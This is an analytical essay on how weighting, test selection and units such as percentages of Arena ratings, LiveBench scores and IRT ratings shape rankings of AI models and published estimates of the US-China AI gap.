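When α is 1, the exponent is zero and every set of weights is equally likely. An α above 1 favours sets close to one sixth each, because the product is largest when the weights are equal. An α below 1 favours sets that put most of the weight on one or two tests. The table shows how far a single test's weight typically differs from one sixth (the standard deviation, calculated from α) and how often Sha and Zhao got a different leader.

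| α | Typical deviation of a weight | Draws with a new leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 percentage points | 63% |
| 1 (uniform) | 14 | 38% |
| 5 | 7 | 19% |
| 10 | 5 | 12% |

In the uniform draws, 23 different models came first at least once. Sha and Zhao conclude that the top spot is "a weighting convention", which goes somewhat too far because uniform draws include many weightings that nobody would defend. In about 19 percent of the draws, one test has more than half of the total weight. The last two rows better represent moderate disagreement among people who want a general measure, and there the original leader stays first in 81 and 88 percent of draws. Still, a small disagreement of five percentage points per test changes the winner about one time in eight.

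The winner under equal weights also ranked only 441st on MATH, though that is still within the top tenth.

The 38 percent may partly reflect near-copies of one model trading places. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed the same leaderboard in *AI Cartography* and point out that many entries are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models. Sha and Zhao count each version as a separate winner. If most of the swaps were between versions of one developer's model, a gap between countries or companies would be steadier than the 38 percent suggests.

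### A stable order and an unstable lead

Sha and Zhao also removed whole tests, which is the same as setting their weights to zero. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that switch. Without MMLU-Pro, τ was 0.946, so about 97 percent of the 10.5 million pairs kept their order. Nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten. But the leader fell to fourth, a variant of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B moved into first, and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 ranks.

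Dropping more tests changed the ranking more. With only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, τ fell to 0.837 and five of the original top ten models stayed in the top ten. Among all sets of four tests, the best reproduced the full ranking with a τ of 0.943 and the worst with 0.764. Even the worst set kept 88 percent of model pairs in the same order.

The broad order can survive while first place changes because the two results concern different pairs of models. The gap between two models on a weighted average is

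gap = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₆d₆,

where dᵢ is the first model's lead on test i, negative if it trails. In a table of thousands, most pairs are far apart. The stronger model usually leads on every test or nearly every test, so few weightings, if any, can reverse the order. These easy pairs dominate τ. Two models at the top are more likely to lead on different tests, and then most of their differences cancel in the average.

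Suppose one model leads another by 10 points on one test and trails by 9 on a second. With equal weights, it leads by 0.5 points overall. If the first test gets 45 percent of the weight and the second 55, it trails by 0.45. For a model that leads by 40 points on the first test and 30 on the second, the same change reduces the overall lead from 35 points to 34.5.

Changing the weights can also change the size of a gap a lot, even when it can't change the order. The invented leader from the first section led its follower by 4, 20 and 2 points. No choice of weights puts the follower ahead, but the gap can be anything from 2 to 20. *The General Stability of Ranking* (2026) treats the stability of the winner, of the top few and of the whole order as separate questions. A capability gap needs stricter stability than any of these, because the distance must be stable as well.

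Changing the weights also affects comparisons of more recent models. *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run an online shop, combines scores for business results, reliability and continuity. The top four models keep their order under three weightings, but the size of the gaps changes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro leads Claude Opus 4.8 by 0.032 under the official weights, 0.028 when reliability counts for more, and 0.041 when only business results count. The largest lead is almost 50% larger than the smallest. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how models change their tone in response to prompts, the top four models are the same under every composite rule tried, but the order of the first three depends on the weights.

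Single benchmarks can have the same problem, since most cover several subjects. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, compared 15 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, each model's rank looked certain. When they treated the subjects as a sample from all those the test might have covered, the possible ranks of neighbouring models overlapped, and any of three models could be fourth. The second treatment seems right for claims about knowledge in general.

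### Two tests, two votes

MMLU-Pro looked like the safest test to remove. Its rank correlation with BBH was 0.96 across all models, and between 0.88 and 0.97 in seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao checked. Hugging Face had noted at the launch that the two were "rather well correlated".

The skill that BBH and MMLU-Pro share therefore counted twice in the average, with a third of the weight, while mathematics had a sixth. Removing MMLU-Pro cut that skill's share to 20 percent, which probably explains how dropping a nearly redundant test could change the leader.

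To measure redundancy across a whole set of tests, Sha and Zhao use what they call effective dimensionality. One first splits the differences between models into uncorrelated components, each a weighted mix of the test scores. If λᵢ is the variance of component i, then

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

ED is 1 if a single component accounts for all the variance, and 6 if six components share it equally. For the leaderboard it was 1.7, with 76 percent of the variance in one component, so the six scores carried about as much separate information as two uncorrelated scores would. For the agent benchmarks in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), one component accounts for 67 percent of the variance.

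That figure holds only for this collection of models. MATH and MuSR had a correlation of about +0.5 across the full leaderboard, but −0.64 in a subset of 188 mostly well-known models. When two tests have a negative correlation ρ, no positively weighted sum of them can have a correlation above √((1 + ρ)/2) with both. That limit is about 0.42 here, so any combined score is a poor summary of at least one of the two skills.

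ED also varied with the strength of the models. In groups of 500 ranked by overall score, it fell from 2.65 among the weakest to 1.40 in the upper middle, then rose to 2.52 among the strongest. Sha and Zhao suggest that it rose because the best models come from developers with different training priorities. A test that correlates highly with the others over the whole table may still distinguish between the strongest models, so that correlation is a weak reason to discard it.

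### Weighting tests by how distinct they are

An alternative is to keep both tests but have them split the weight of one. Berriaud (2025) set out the general principle in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* that, given a measure of distance between tests, near-identical ones should split their weight so that nobody can sway the result by adding copies.

Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, applied this idea to 148 benchmarks and 354 model configurations, using scores that developers had published. Only a tenth of the table was full. An embedding model turned each benchmark's written description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions ended up close together. The weight of benchmark i is then proportional to

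1 / Σⱼ exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2h²),

where dᵢⱼ is its distance from benchmark j and h sets how close two benchmarks must be to count as similar. The sum includes the benchmark itself, at distance zero. A benchmark with no near neighbours has a sum of 1 and keeps its whole vote, while two identical ones have sums of 2 and get half a vote each.

To test the method, Lin and Lin took each of eight existing benchmarks in turn, added four copies of it, and recalculated the ranking. With equal weights, models moved an average of 1.95 places, although the copies contained no new information. With the new weights, they moved an average of 0.63 places, though some models still moved by up to 44.

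The new weights made the ranking steadier without making it noticeably more accurate. Lin and Lin checked how well each ranking predicted the order of models on benchmarks they had held back. In the larger of two comparisons, the average correlation was 0.802 with the new weights and 0.799 with equal ones, a difference that was not significant. Using the full pool of benchmarks instead of ten selected ones helped more, raising the correlation from 0.765 to 0.802. This is a good reason to share weight among similar tests instead of deleting them.

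At first, the weighting did worse than equal weights when many scores were missing. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on its four copies, the average movement was 0.76 places, against 0.68 with equal weights. The original and its copies each had a fifth of the weight meant for that skill, so a model tested only on the original lost the other four-fifths. Lin and Lin fixed this by counting similar benchmarks separately for each model, among only those it had been tested on, which reduced the average movement to 0.15 places.

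Copies also arise without anyone intending to tilt a ranking. Lin and Lin added outside testers' repeat measurements of thirteen benchmarks, which raised those benchmarks' share of the total weight from 34 to 44 percent under equal weighting. Their share rose only to 36 percent under the corrected method.

The method may well miss pairs like BBH and MMLU-Pro, though, because it compares descriptions and works mainly when listings are nearly identical. BBH's logic and language tasks are described differently from MMLU-Pro's exam questions, even if both benchmarks rank models in the same order. Weighting by correlation would catch that pair, but the OECD handbook's caution about correlated measures would still apply.

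### The trade-off between diversity and stability

Choosing tests that are as different as possible reduces duplication, but *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) shows that it also makes rankings less stable. The paper treats tests as voters and models as candidates, so that Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections applies. The theorem implies that no index based only on each test's ranking of the models can always respect unanimous agreement among the tests, prevent one test from determining the result, and keep the order of two models independent of which other models are included.

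The last condition is the one that fails in practice. In Zhang and Hardt's example, three models compete on nine tests, and the index counts how often each beats another. The first two models tie with 10 wins each. Then a fourth model enters, and the original three keep their order on every test. The first model beats the newcomer on six tests and the second beats it on all nine, so the second now leads by 19 wins to 16. (The paper gives the first model 17, apparently a slip.)

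Arrow's theorem doesn't cover indices that average scores, so Zhang and Hardt studied seven of these by experiment. They replaced part of a test's answer key with random answers, which shrinks the differences between models' scores on that test proportionally, just as lowering its weight would. They then used an algorithm to search for the mixture of real and random answers that would reorder the models most. Across the benchmarks, the size of this worst-case reordering correlated at 0.96 with how much the tests disagreed.

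The first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard was among the most diverse and least stable benchmarks. The search reversed the order of 54 percent of the pairs among its top 100 models, compared with 11 percent for GLUE, an older collection of similar language tests. Both figures are extreme cases because a test could lose up to 99 percent of its valid answers. When every test had to keep at least half, the leaderboard's figure fell to 13 percent.

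If all tests rank the models identically, no weighting can change the order, and the more the tests disagree, the more the weights matter. In the second version of the leaderboard, the tests overlapped heavily and the broad order was stable, but first place still depended on the weights.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) studies cases of milder conflict, in which the models can be placed along a line so that each measure ranks one position highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Arrow's result doesn't rule out a consistent combined ranking when the measures agree to that extent.

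Some of the disagreement between tests may also come from unequal preparation. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) adapts models to a task with reinforcement learning before scoring them. The models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, then agreed much more closely. Adapting models this way could make an index more stable without removing any tests. It would also change what the gap measures, from how well two models perform as released to how well they could perform with similar preparation.

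## The 2.7 percent gap in Stanford's 2026 AI Index

Stanford HAI took the 2.7 percent gap, the most widely quoted gap of 2026, from a single leaderboard, Arena, which rates models by people's votes. The problem with the figure is its unit. Weighting played no part, because the figure doesn't combine different tests.

### A percentage of a rating

The 2.7 percent figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index. In March 2026, the top US model on Arena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had a rating of 1,464. Dividing the 39-point difference by the Chinese model's rating gives 2.66 percent, which rounds to the published 2.7. Dividing by the US model's rating instead would have given 2.59 percent, which rounds to 2.6.

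The choice of denominator probably also explains why the chapter has two figures for the lead of closed models over open-weight ones. Closed models lead by 49 points, 1,503 to 1,454. The lead is 3.3 percent in the highlights, which matches dividing by the leader's rating, and 3.4 percent in the main text, which matches dividing by the follower's.

A tenth of a percentage point hardly matters compared with the scale's arbitrary zero point. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the two models would be rated 503 and 464, and the lead would be 8.4 percent. If Arena added 1,000 instead, the lead would be 1.6 percent. Neither change would alter any prediction about how people vote.

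The problem is clearer with older ratings. In May 2023 the leading US model, OpenAI's GPT-4, had a rating of 1,322. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, puts the best Chinese model of that month below 1,000, so GPT-4 led by more than 32 percent. Subtracting 1,000 from both ratings would make the Chinese model's rating negative and the percentage meaningless.

### What the ratings predict about votes

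An expected win rate doesn't depend on where the scale begins. A lead of 39 points gives an expected win rate of 55.6 percent. The table lists the expected win rates for earlier gaps between the best US and Chinese models. The 103-point gap for January 2024 comes from Voronoi's *Comparing U.S. vs. Chinese AI Model Performance*, a chart of data from the AI Index's 2025 edition.

| Month | AI Index edition | Gap in points | Gap in percent | Expected US win rate |
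|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 2026 | over 322 | over 32 | over 86% |
| January 2024 | 2025 | 103 | 9.26 | 64.4% |
| February 2025 | 2025 | 23 | 1.70 | 53.3% |
| February 2025 | 2026 | 5 | 0.4 | 50.7% |
| March 2026 | 2026 | 39 | 2.7 | 55.6% |

The AI Index is right that the gap has narrowed enormously on this measure. In May 2023, voters would have preferred GPT-4's answer to the best Chinese model's more than six times in seven. By March 2026, they would have preferred the best US model's answer to the best Chinese model's about five times in nine.

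OpenAI's best model was 22 points behind Anthropic's, so more than half of the remaining 39 points lay between two American companies. ByteDance's best model was only 17 points behind OpenAI's. DeepSeek was further back, 79 points behind Anthropic, which gives Anthropic's model an expected win rate of 61 percent against DeepSeek's. A summary by the United Nations University (UNU) is therefore wrong to place Anthropic, xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek all within 25 points of each other, though the four American companies were that close.

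Stanford HAI also writes that US and Chinese models have traded places at the top several times since early 2025, but it prints limited evidence for this. One passage says DeepSeek had "matched and surpassed" the top US systems by February 2025, while another says DeepSeek's R1 trailed OpenAI's o1 that month by 5 points, 1,400 to 1,405. Both could be true, since models that close can swap places as new votes come in. If so, the lead changed hands while the models were practically tied, and no Chinese model took a clear lead. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* still treats it as an open question whether a Chinese model will reach first place on a major leaderboard and hold it for long. On Epoch AI's index, which uses test scores instead of votes, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

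The two rows for February 2025 use the same leaderboard but give different results. In the 2025 edition, Google had the top US model, rated 1,385, and DeepSeek had 1,362. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI had the top US model, and the gap was 5 points instead of 23. The most likely reason is a setting called style control, which Stanford HAI used for the 2026 edition. It estimates how much an answer's length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the ratings. If so, this one setting changed the gap by 18 points, almost half of the gap in March 2026, and changed which company had the top US model.

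Small differences are also statistically uncertain. The top 15 models on Arena spanned roughly 46 points in early 2026, and Stanford HAI notes that many of their confidence intervals overlapped. Its chapter lists the top rating as 1,503 in one chart and about 1,510 in another, perhaps because the charts use data from different days.

### What the votes leave out

On Arena, a visitor writes a prompt, two models answer it anonymously, and the visitor votes for the answer they prefer. This has advantages over an exam because the prompts come from people who want something, and voters can reward clarity and helpfulness, which an answer key can't measure. A company that sells a chatbot has good reason to care about the result.

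But voters can prefer a wrong answer to a right one, particularly on subjects they don't understand well. In the chapter, Stanford HAI warns of this and of voters' biases toward longer answers, certain styles, or whichever answer appears first. It treats Arena as a complement to other tests, not as an absolute measure of a model's quality. Few people who quote the 2.7 percent figure repeat the warning.

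Companies can also optimize their models for Arena's votes. Stanford HAI cites research by Singh and colleagues, who argued that developers can distort the rankings by testing or swapping several variants of a model without disclosing it. They also found that training on more data from Arena-style conversations improves results on tests derived from Arena. In 2025, critics accused Meta of using special variants of Llama 4 to climb leaderboards, which Meta disputed. It isn't clear whether such practices make the US-China gap look larger or smaller, since developers in either country could use them.

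A more basic limit would remain even if every vote were honest and well informed. An expected win rate of 55.6 percent can come about in very different ways. The leader's answers might be slightly better on every kind of prompt, so that it wins 55.6 percent of votes whatever people ask. Or the two models might be equally good on 89 percent of prompts, where voters in effect toss a coin, while the leader wins every vote on the other 11 percent:

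0.89 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.555.

In the second case, the leader is far better at something most visitors never ask for, perhaps hard mathematics or long programs. Both cases produce almost the same rating gap. As models improve, both will answer more everyday prompts well, and the gap will tend to shrink even if the difference on the hardest prompts stays the same. This is a form of saturation, although Arena ratings have no maximum.

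Votes on single answers are also a weak measure of how well models do work that takes many steps. The same chapter includes the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests how well models use software tools. The best US model on it, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 77.5 percent, and the best Chinese model, GLM-4.6, scored 72.4 percent. These are different models from the two in the headline, so the comparison is loose. Still, the 5-point gap in tool use is a better starting point than the 39-point gap in votes for judging who is ahead at building AI agents.

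Caixin Global's headline *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) would be fair if "performance" meant performance in these votes. Most readers will take it to mean capability in general, and Stanford HAI encourages that reading by writing that the "AI model performance gap has effectively closed".

### From percentage points to percent

Some press accounts added a mistake of their own. TNW's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that the gap had fallen to 2.7 percent, from a range of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures do not come from Arena, so the apparent fall of at least 85 percent is not a change on a single measure.

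They come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which compared the best US and Chinese models on four tests. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, MMMU of questions that also involve images, MATH of competition problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks. The gaps are differences in the percentage of questions answered correctly:

| Test | Gap at end of 2023 | Gap at end of 2024 |
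|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | 31.6 | 3.7 |

TNW therefore compared a difference in accuracy with a percentage of a rating. It also misdated these gaps, which are from the end of 2023, and should have started the range at 13.5, the gap on MMMU. Later, the article describes the 2.7 percent as a lead of "less than three percentage points", which would make sense only if Arena ratings were percentages.

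Comparing gaps measured in the same unit gives a different timeline. On the four tests, the gaps fell from between 13.5 and 31.6 points to between 0.3 and 8.1 during 2024, so most of the narrowing took place more than a year before the 2.7 percent figure. On Arena, the 2026 edition shows the gap growing from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026. Stanford HAI correctly describes this as a fluctuation. TNW concluded that the gap was "2.7% and shrinking", although it had grown between those two dates.

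Rogelberg avoided the problem by giving ratings for both years. In 2023, one rating was above 1,300 and the other was below 1,000, while in 2026 the two were 39 points apart. That comparison is sound, apart from the 2.7 percent figure she added.

### How much of the MMLU gap closed because the test ran out

The gap on MMLU fell from 17.5 points to 0.3, but MMLU was nearly saturated by the end of 2024, which would have shrunk the gap in points even without any catching up. The fall therefore may not be the strongest evidence of catching up in either edition, as it appears to be. Log-odds can help separate the effect of saturation from catching up.

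On MMMU, Stanford HAI gives the best score for each year as 59.4 percent for Google's Gemini at the end of 2023 and 78.2 percent for OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Subtracting the gaps of 13.5 and 8.1 points puts the best Chinese models at 45.9 and 70.1 percent. The gap fell by 40 percent in points, but by only 22 percent in log-odds, from 0.54 to 0.43. Measured in log-odds, Chinese models narrowed the gap about half as much as the points suggest.

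For MMLU one can get quite far with the gaps alone. A gap of a given number of points is smallest in log-odds when the two scores lie evenly on either side of 50 percent. For 17.5 points, those scores are 58.75 and 41.25, and the gap in log-odds is 0.71. Whatever the real scores were at the end of 2023, the gap can't have been smaller than that. A gap of 0.3 points reaches 0.71 in log-odds only if the leader scores about 99.7 percent. The same calculation for all four tests gives the score that the leader would have needed at the end of 2024 for the gap in log-odds to be as large as its smallest possible value a year earlier:

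| Test | Smallest possible gap at end of 2023, in log-odds | Leader's score needed at end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.71 | 99.7% |
| MMMU | 0.54 | 85.5% |
| MATH | 0.99 | 99.0% |
| HumanEval | 1.31 | 98.6% |

The best models of 2024 scored around 90 percent on MMLU, where a gap of 0.3 points is about 0.03 in log-odds. Saturation therefore can't explain why the gap shrank, and Chinese models did learn to answer MMLU's questions about as well as American ones. The evidence from HumanEval is weaker, because the catching up would be in doubt if the leading model scored 98.6 percent or higher, and Stanford HAI lists HumanEval among the benchmarks that models had saturated.

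Saturation still affects what the remaining 0.3 points can mean. Stanford HAI gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, which were about 1 point apart on MMLU but 9 points apart on the harder MMLU-Pro. Converting the MMLU scores to log-odds would not have revealed this larger difference. A 9-point gap is always at least 0.36 in log-odds, and a 1-point gap is that large only when the leader scores nearly 98 percent, which GPT-4o did not. When two models get most questions right and fail many of the same ones, only harder questions, not a change of scale, can show which is better.

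So two models that tie on MMLU could score far apart on a harder test of the same knowledge. The 8.1-point gap on MMMU at the same date fits this, since the best model still got more than a fifth of the questions wrong. The gap isn't proof, because MMMU also tests image understanding, and Chinese developers may have been weaker at that.

The top scores on MMLU-Pro have since converged too. In early 2026 the top 15 models all scored between 87 and just over 91 percent. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored 89.3 percent, while the company's GPT-5.2, released a year later, scored 87.4. The best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5, also beat GPT-5.2, with 87.8. Inferring from these scores that Alibaba had overtaken OpenAI would be as odd as inferring that OpenAI's models got worse during 2025.

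### Bloomberg Intelligence's 6 percent

Bloomberg Intelligence, the financial news company's research arm, put the gap at 6 percent in June 2026. According to TNW's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, it had been 9 percent in May and had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months. In October the analysts lowered their figure to 3 percent.

The 3 percent gap in the October update is a percentage of a LiveBench score, not a difference in percentage points. LiveBench is a benchmark whose makers regularly add new questions so that models are unlikely to have trained on them. 14ymedio's *China redujo "drásticamente" la ventaja de EE UU en IA* (2026), a news agency report, gives the underlying scores. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 was first with 83.4, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was sixth with 81.1. The difference is 2.3 points, which would round to 2, but it is 2.8 percent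 of either model's score, which rounds to 3.

TNW doesn't give the June scores, but it cites the same ranking, so Bloomberg Intelligence most likely calculated the 6 percent gap in the same way. If the leading model scored about 80, that gap would be roughly 5 points. LiveBench's overall score averages results from several kinds of task, including reasoning, mathematics and coding, but the October gap compares a single Chinese model with a single American one.

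Unlike an Arena rating, a LiveBench score has a true zero, but the percentage gap still depends on whether one compares points earned or points missed. Fable 5.1, the American model, scored 83.4 out of 100, about 3 percent more than the 81.1 scored by the Chinese model, V4.1 Flash. But V4.1 Flash missed 18.9 points and Fable 5.1 missed 16.6, a difference of 14 percent. An investor who wants to know whether customers will notice the difference might reasonably use the 3 percent figure, while someone deciding whether to let the model work unsupervised should use the 14 percent figure.

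Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea reads the decline as a trend. The improvement did not depend on one company, which gives his reading some support. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi preceded the June figure, and DeepSeek's model preceded the October one. But the gap between two countries' best models narrows whenever the follower releases a strong model and widens when the leader does, so a figure taken just after a Chinese release will be lower than usual. LiveBench also changes its questions, which makes it harder for models to have memorised the answers but means that the 15 percent figure from the start of the year and the 3 percent figure from the autumn may be based on partly different tests.

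China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's 3 percent and Stanford's 2.7 percent without mentioning that one is a share of a test score and the other a share of a rating. The two measures were far apart in the spring of 2026, even though these figures seem to confirm each other. Stanford's gap was 2.7 percent in March, while Bloomberg Intelligence's was 9 percent in May, after a year in which it had averaged 10 to 15. A reader who plotted the published figures as one line would conclude that China fell far behind between March and May and then recovered by October. In Bloomberg Intelligence's own figures, the gap only shrank, from 15 percent at the start of the year to 9, then 6, then 3.

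## The eight-month gap in the US government's test of DeepSeek V4

Stanford HAI and Bloomberg Intelligence each took two scores from another organisation's leaderboard and expressed the difference as a percentage. To estimate the eight-month gap, CAISI ran the tests itself, fitted a statistical model to the results, and looked for the American model that had reached the same level earlier. Its figure therefore depends on nearly all the choices that go into an index, and CAISI published enough detail for readers to redo some of them by hand.

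### From nine tests to one rating

DeepSeek released V4 Pro in late April 2026, and CAISI published its evaluation on May 1. The table gives percentage scores for V4 and two American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The weights are the ones CAISI's rule would give if only these nine benchmarks counted.

| Domain | Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
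| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 20% | 71 | 46 | 32 (estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 10% | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 10% | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 10% | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 10% | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 20% | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 6.7% | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 6.7% | 96 | 95 | 96 |
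| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 6.7% | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| **Rating** | | | **1260 ± 28** | **999 ± 27** | **800 ± 28** |

SWE-Bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs, and PortBench tests whether it can rewrite a working command-line program in a different programming language.

CAISI fit its one-parameter IRT model by searching for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most likely. The weights determine how much each benchmark counts in that search. Without them, the 489 tasks of SWE-Bench Verified would count about sixteen times as much as the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME. The fit also included seven older benchmarks and a total of 35 models, which help put old and new models on one scale.

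CAISI reports ability on an Elo-type scale, on which GPT-5.5 leads V4 by 460 points. Since 10^(460/400) is about 14, the fitted model gives GPT-5.5 fourteen times V4's odds of solving any given task. On a task where V4 has a 50 percent chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed 93 percent of the time.

The scores in the table look much closer than fourteenfold odds would suggest. On the hacking test, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 71 to 29 and V4's are 32 to 68, a ratio of about 5, and most other tests give a smaller ratio. (OTIS-AIME gives an infinite one, because GPT-5.5 made no mistakes.) Part of the reason is that the fourteenfold odds apply to single tasks, while each score averages over easy and hard ones. Suppose a test has three equal groups of tasks, and V4 solves 90 percent of the first, 10 percent of the second and 1 percent of the third. With fourteen times the odds on each task, GPT-5.5 solves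 about 99, 61 and 12 percent. The averages are 34 percent for V4 and 58 percent for GPT-5.5, and the odds calculated from them differ by less than a factor of three. Both models solve most of the easy tasks and fail most of the hard ones, so those two groups add little to the gap between the averages.

The intervals after the ratings are 95 percent confidence intervals. If the errors are independent, the lead of 460 points is uncertain by about plus or minus 40, which puts the odds ratio between 11 and 18. The intervals don't account for uncertainty from the choice of tests or equation, so they would be just as narrow if CAISI had chosen nine tests that all favoured one side.

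The equation may be less reliable here than in schools. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data that the standard methods were designed for. A school exam may have thousands of students and a few dozen questions. CAISI had 35 models and many hundreds of tasks, so it had at most 35 results from which to estimate each task's difficulty. The ability estimates should be more reliable than the difficulty estimates, since each uses results from hundreds of tasks. But averaging over many tasks can't correct for an equation that assumes the same gap across all of them. GPT-5.5's lead over V4 ranges from zero on one mathematics contest to 39 points in hacking.

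### From 460 points to eight months

CAISI found that V4 performs about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier. It also drew separate trend lines through the best American and the best Chinese models, and the American line runs about eight months ahead.

V4's match with GPT-5 hardly depends on the size of GPT-5.5's lead. GPT-5.5 came out in the same week as V4. If OpenAI had held it back for a month, the best American model in the table would have been Opus 4.6, and V4 would have trailed by 199 points instead of 460. V4 would still have matched GPT-5, which came out in August 2025.

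Converting points into months also depends on how fast the leading models improved, which varied. If GPT-5's rating was about 800, American models gained about 200 points in the six months to Opus 4.6 in February 2026, or 33 a month. They then gained 261 points in the two and a half months to GPT-5.5, or about 100 a month. A gap of 460 points would be fourteen months at the slower pace and less than five at the faster one.

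The match with GPT-5 is odd in one respect. CAISI's table for V4 doesn't list GPT-5, but CAISI had published GPT-5's scores in December 2025, in an evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. Four tests appear in both tables, and V4 did better than GPT-5 on all of them:

| Test | GPT-5 | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 63 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 87 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | 92 | 97 |
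| SMT 2025 | 92 | 96 |

For the two models to be level overall, GPT-5 must have been ahead on other tests, most likely on hacking. In December, GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent of Cybench, an older hacking benchmark, while no Chinese model in the table got above 40. CAISI may also have changed some settings between the two evaluations, which would make the comparison less exact. Still, the idea that V4 is interchangeable with GPT-5 would mislead someone who wants a model to fix bugs or answer science questions.

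### Redoing the average by hand

The simplest check on CAISI's result is to leave out the statistical model and average the gaps between GPT-5.5 and V4 in percentage points. The nine gaps, in the order of the table, are 39, 7, 34, 5, 6, 33, 3, 0 and 3. Their average is 14.4 points if every benchmark counts equally. The five domain averages are 39, 20.5, 5.5, 33 and 2, so the average gap is 20.0 points if every domain counts equally.

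Most of this gap comes from three tests: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI points out that DeepSeek left these tests out of its own report and that V4 does worse on them. Without them, the gap is 4.0 points if benchmarks are weighted equally and 4.8 if domains are.

| | All nine tests | Without the three |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per benchmark | 14.4 | 4.0 |
| Equal weight per domain | 20.0 | 4.8 |

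The first-order indices used for country rankings measure how much of the variance in the results each choice explains. If all four results are equally likely, their variance is 44.9. The average gap is 17.2 with the three tests and 4.4 without them, and the variance of those two averages is 41.0. Test selection therefore explains about 91 percent of the variance. The average gaps under the two weighting rules are 9.2 and 12.4, so the same calculation gives 6 percent for the weighting rule. The remaining 3 percent comes from the interaction between the two choices, because the weighting of the domains affects the gap more when the three tests are included.

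This calculation illustrates the method but does not refit CAISI's model, which uses individual tasks and includes seven more benchmarks. The shares of variance also depend heavily on which alternatives are considered. Removing the three tests with the largest gaps was bound to make test selection look important. If the only alternative is to drop the hacking test, because V4's score there is an estimate, the gap falls to 11.4 points with benchmarks weighted equally and 15.3 with domains weighted equally. Test selection then explains 40 percent of the variance and weighting 58 percent.

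DeepSeek's choice of tests doesn't explain the pattern on its own either. Its report includes only two of CAISI's nine tests, SWE-Bench Verified and GPQA-Diamond. Besides those three tests, it omits four others (FrontierScience and the mathematics contests), on which V4 trails by an average of less than 3 points. On the two shared tests alone, the gap is 6.5 points under either weighting, more than the 4.0 or 4.8 points left after removing only the three.

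NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has published advice on this kind of analysis. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should state their statistical model explicitly, partly because this lets them measure how much of the variance in results comes from each source. A similar breakdown showing how much the eight-month figure varies with the choice of tests would make it much easier to judge.

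### Four wins out of nine, and 199 points behind

V4 scores higher than Opus 4.6 on FrontierScience and all three mathematics contests, which make up four of the nine tests. Yet V4's rating is 199 points lower, which means Opus 4.6 should have about three times V4's odds of solving any given task.

The main reason is that V4 leads by only 1 to 5 points on the four tests it wins, while Opus 4.6 leads by 14 points in hacking, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. The weights widen the difference, because V4's four wins carry 30 percent of the nine tests' weight and these three losses carry 50 percent. Opus 4.6's average lead is 4.8 points if each benchmark counts equally and 7.7 if each domain does.

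Without the three tests, which model leads depends on the weighting. V4 leads by 0.7 points if each benchmark counts equally, and Opus 4.6 leads by 0.6 points if each domain counts equally.

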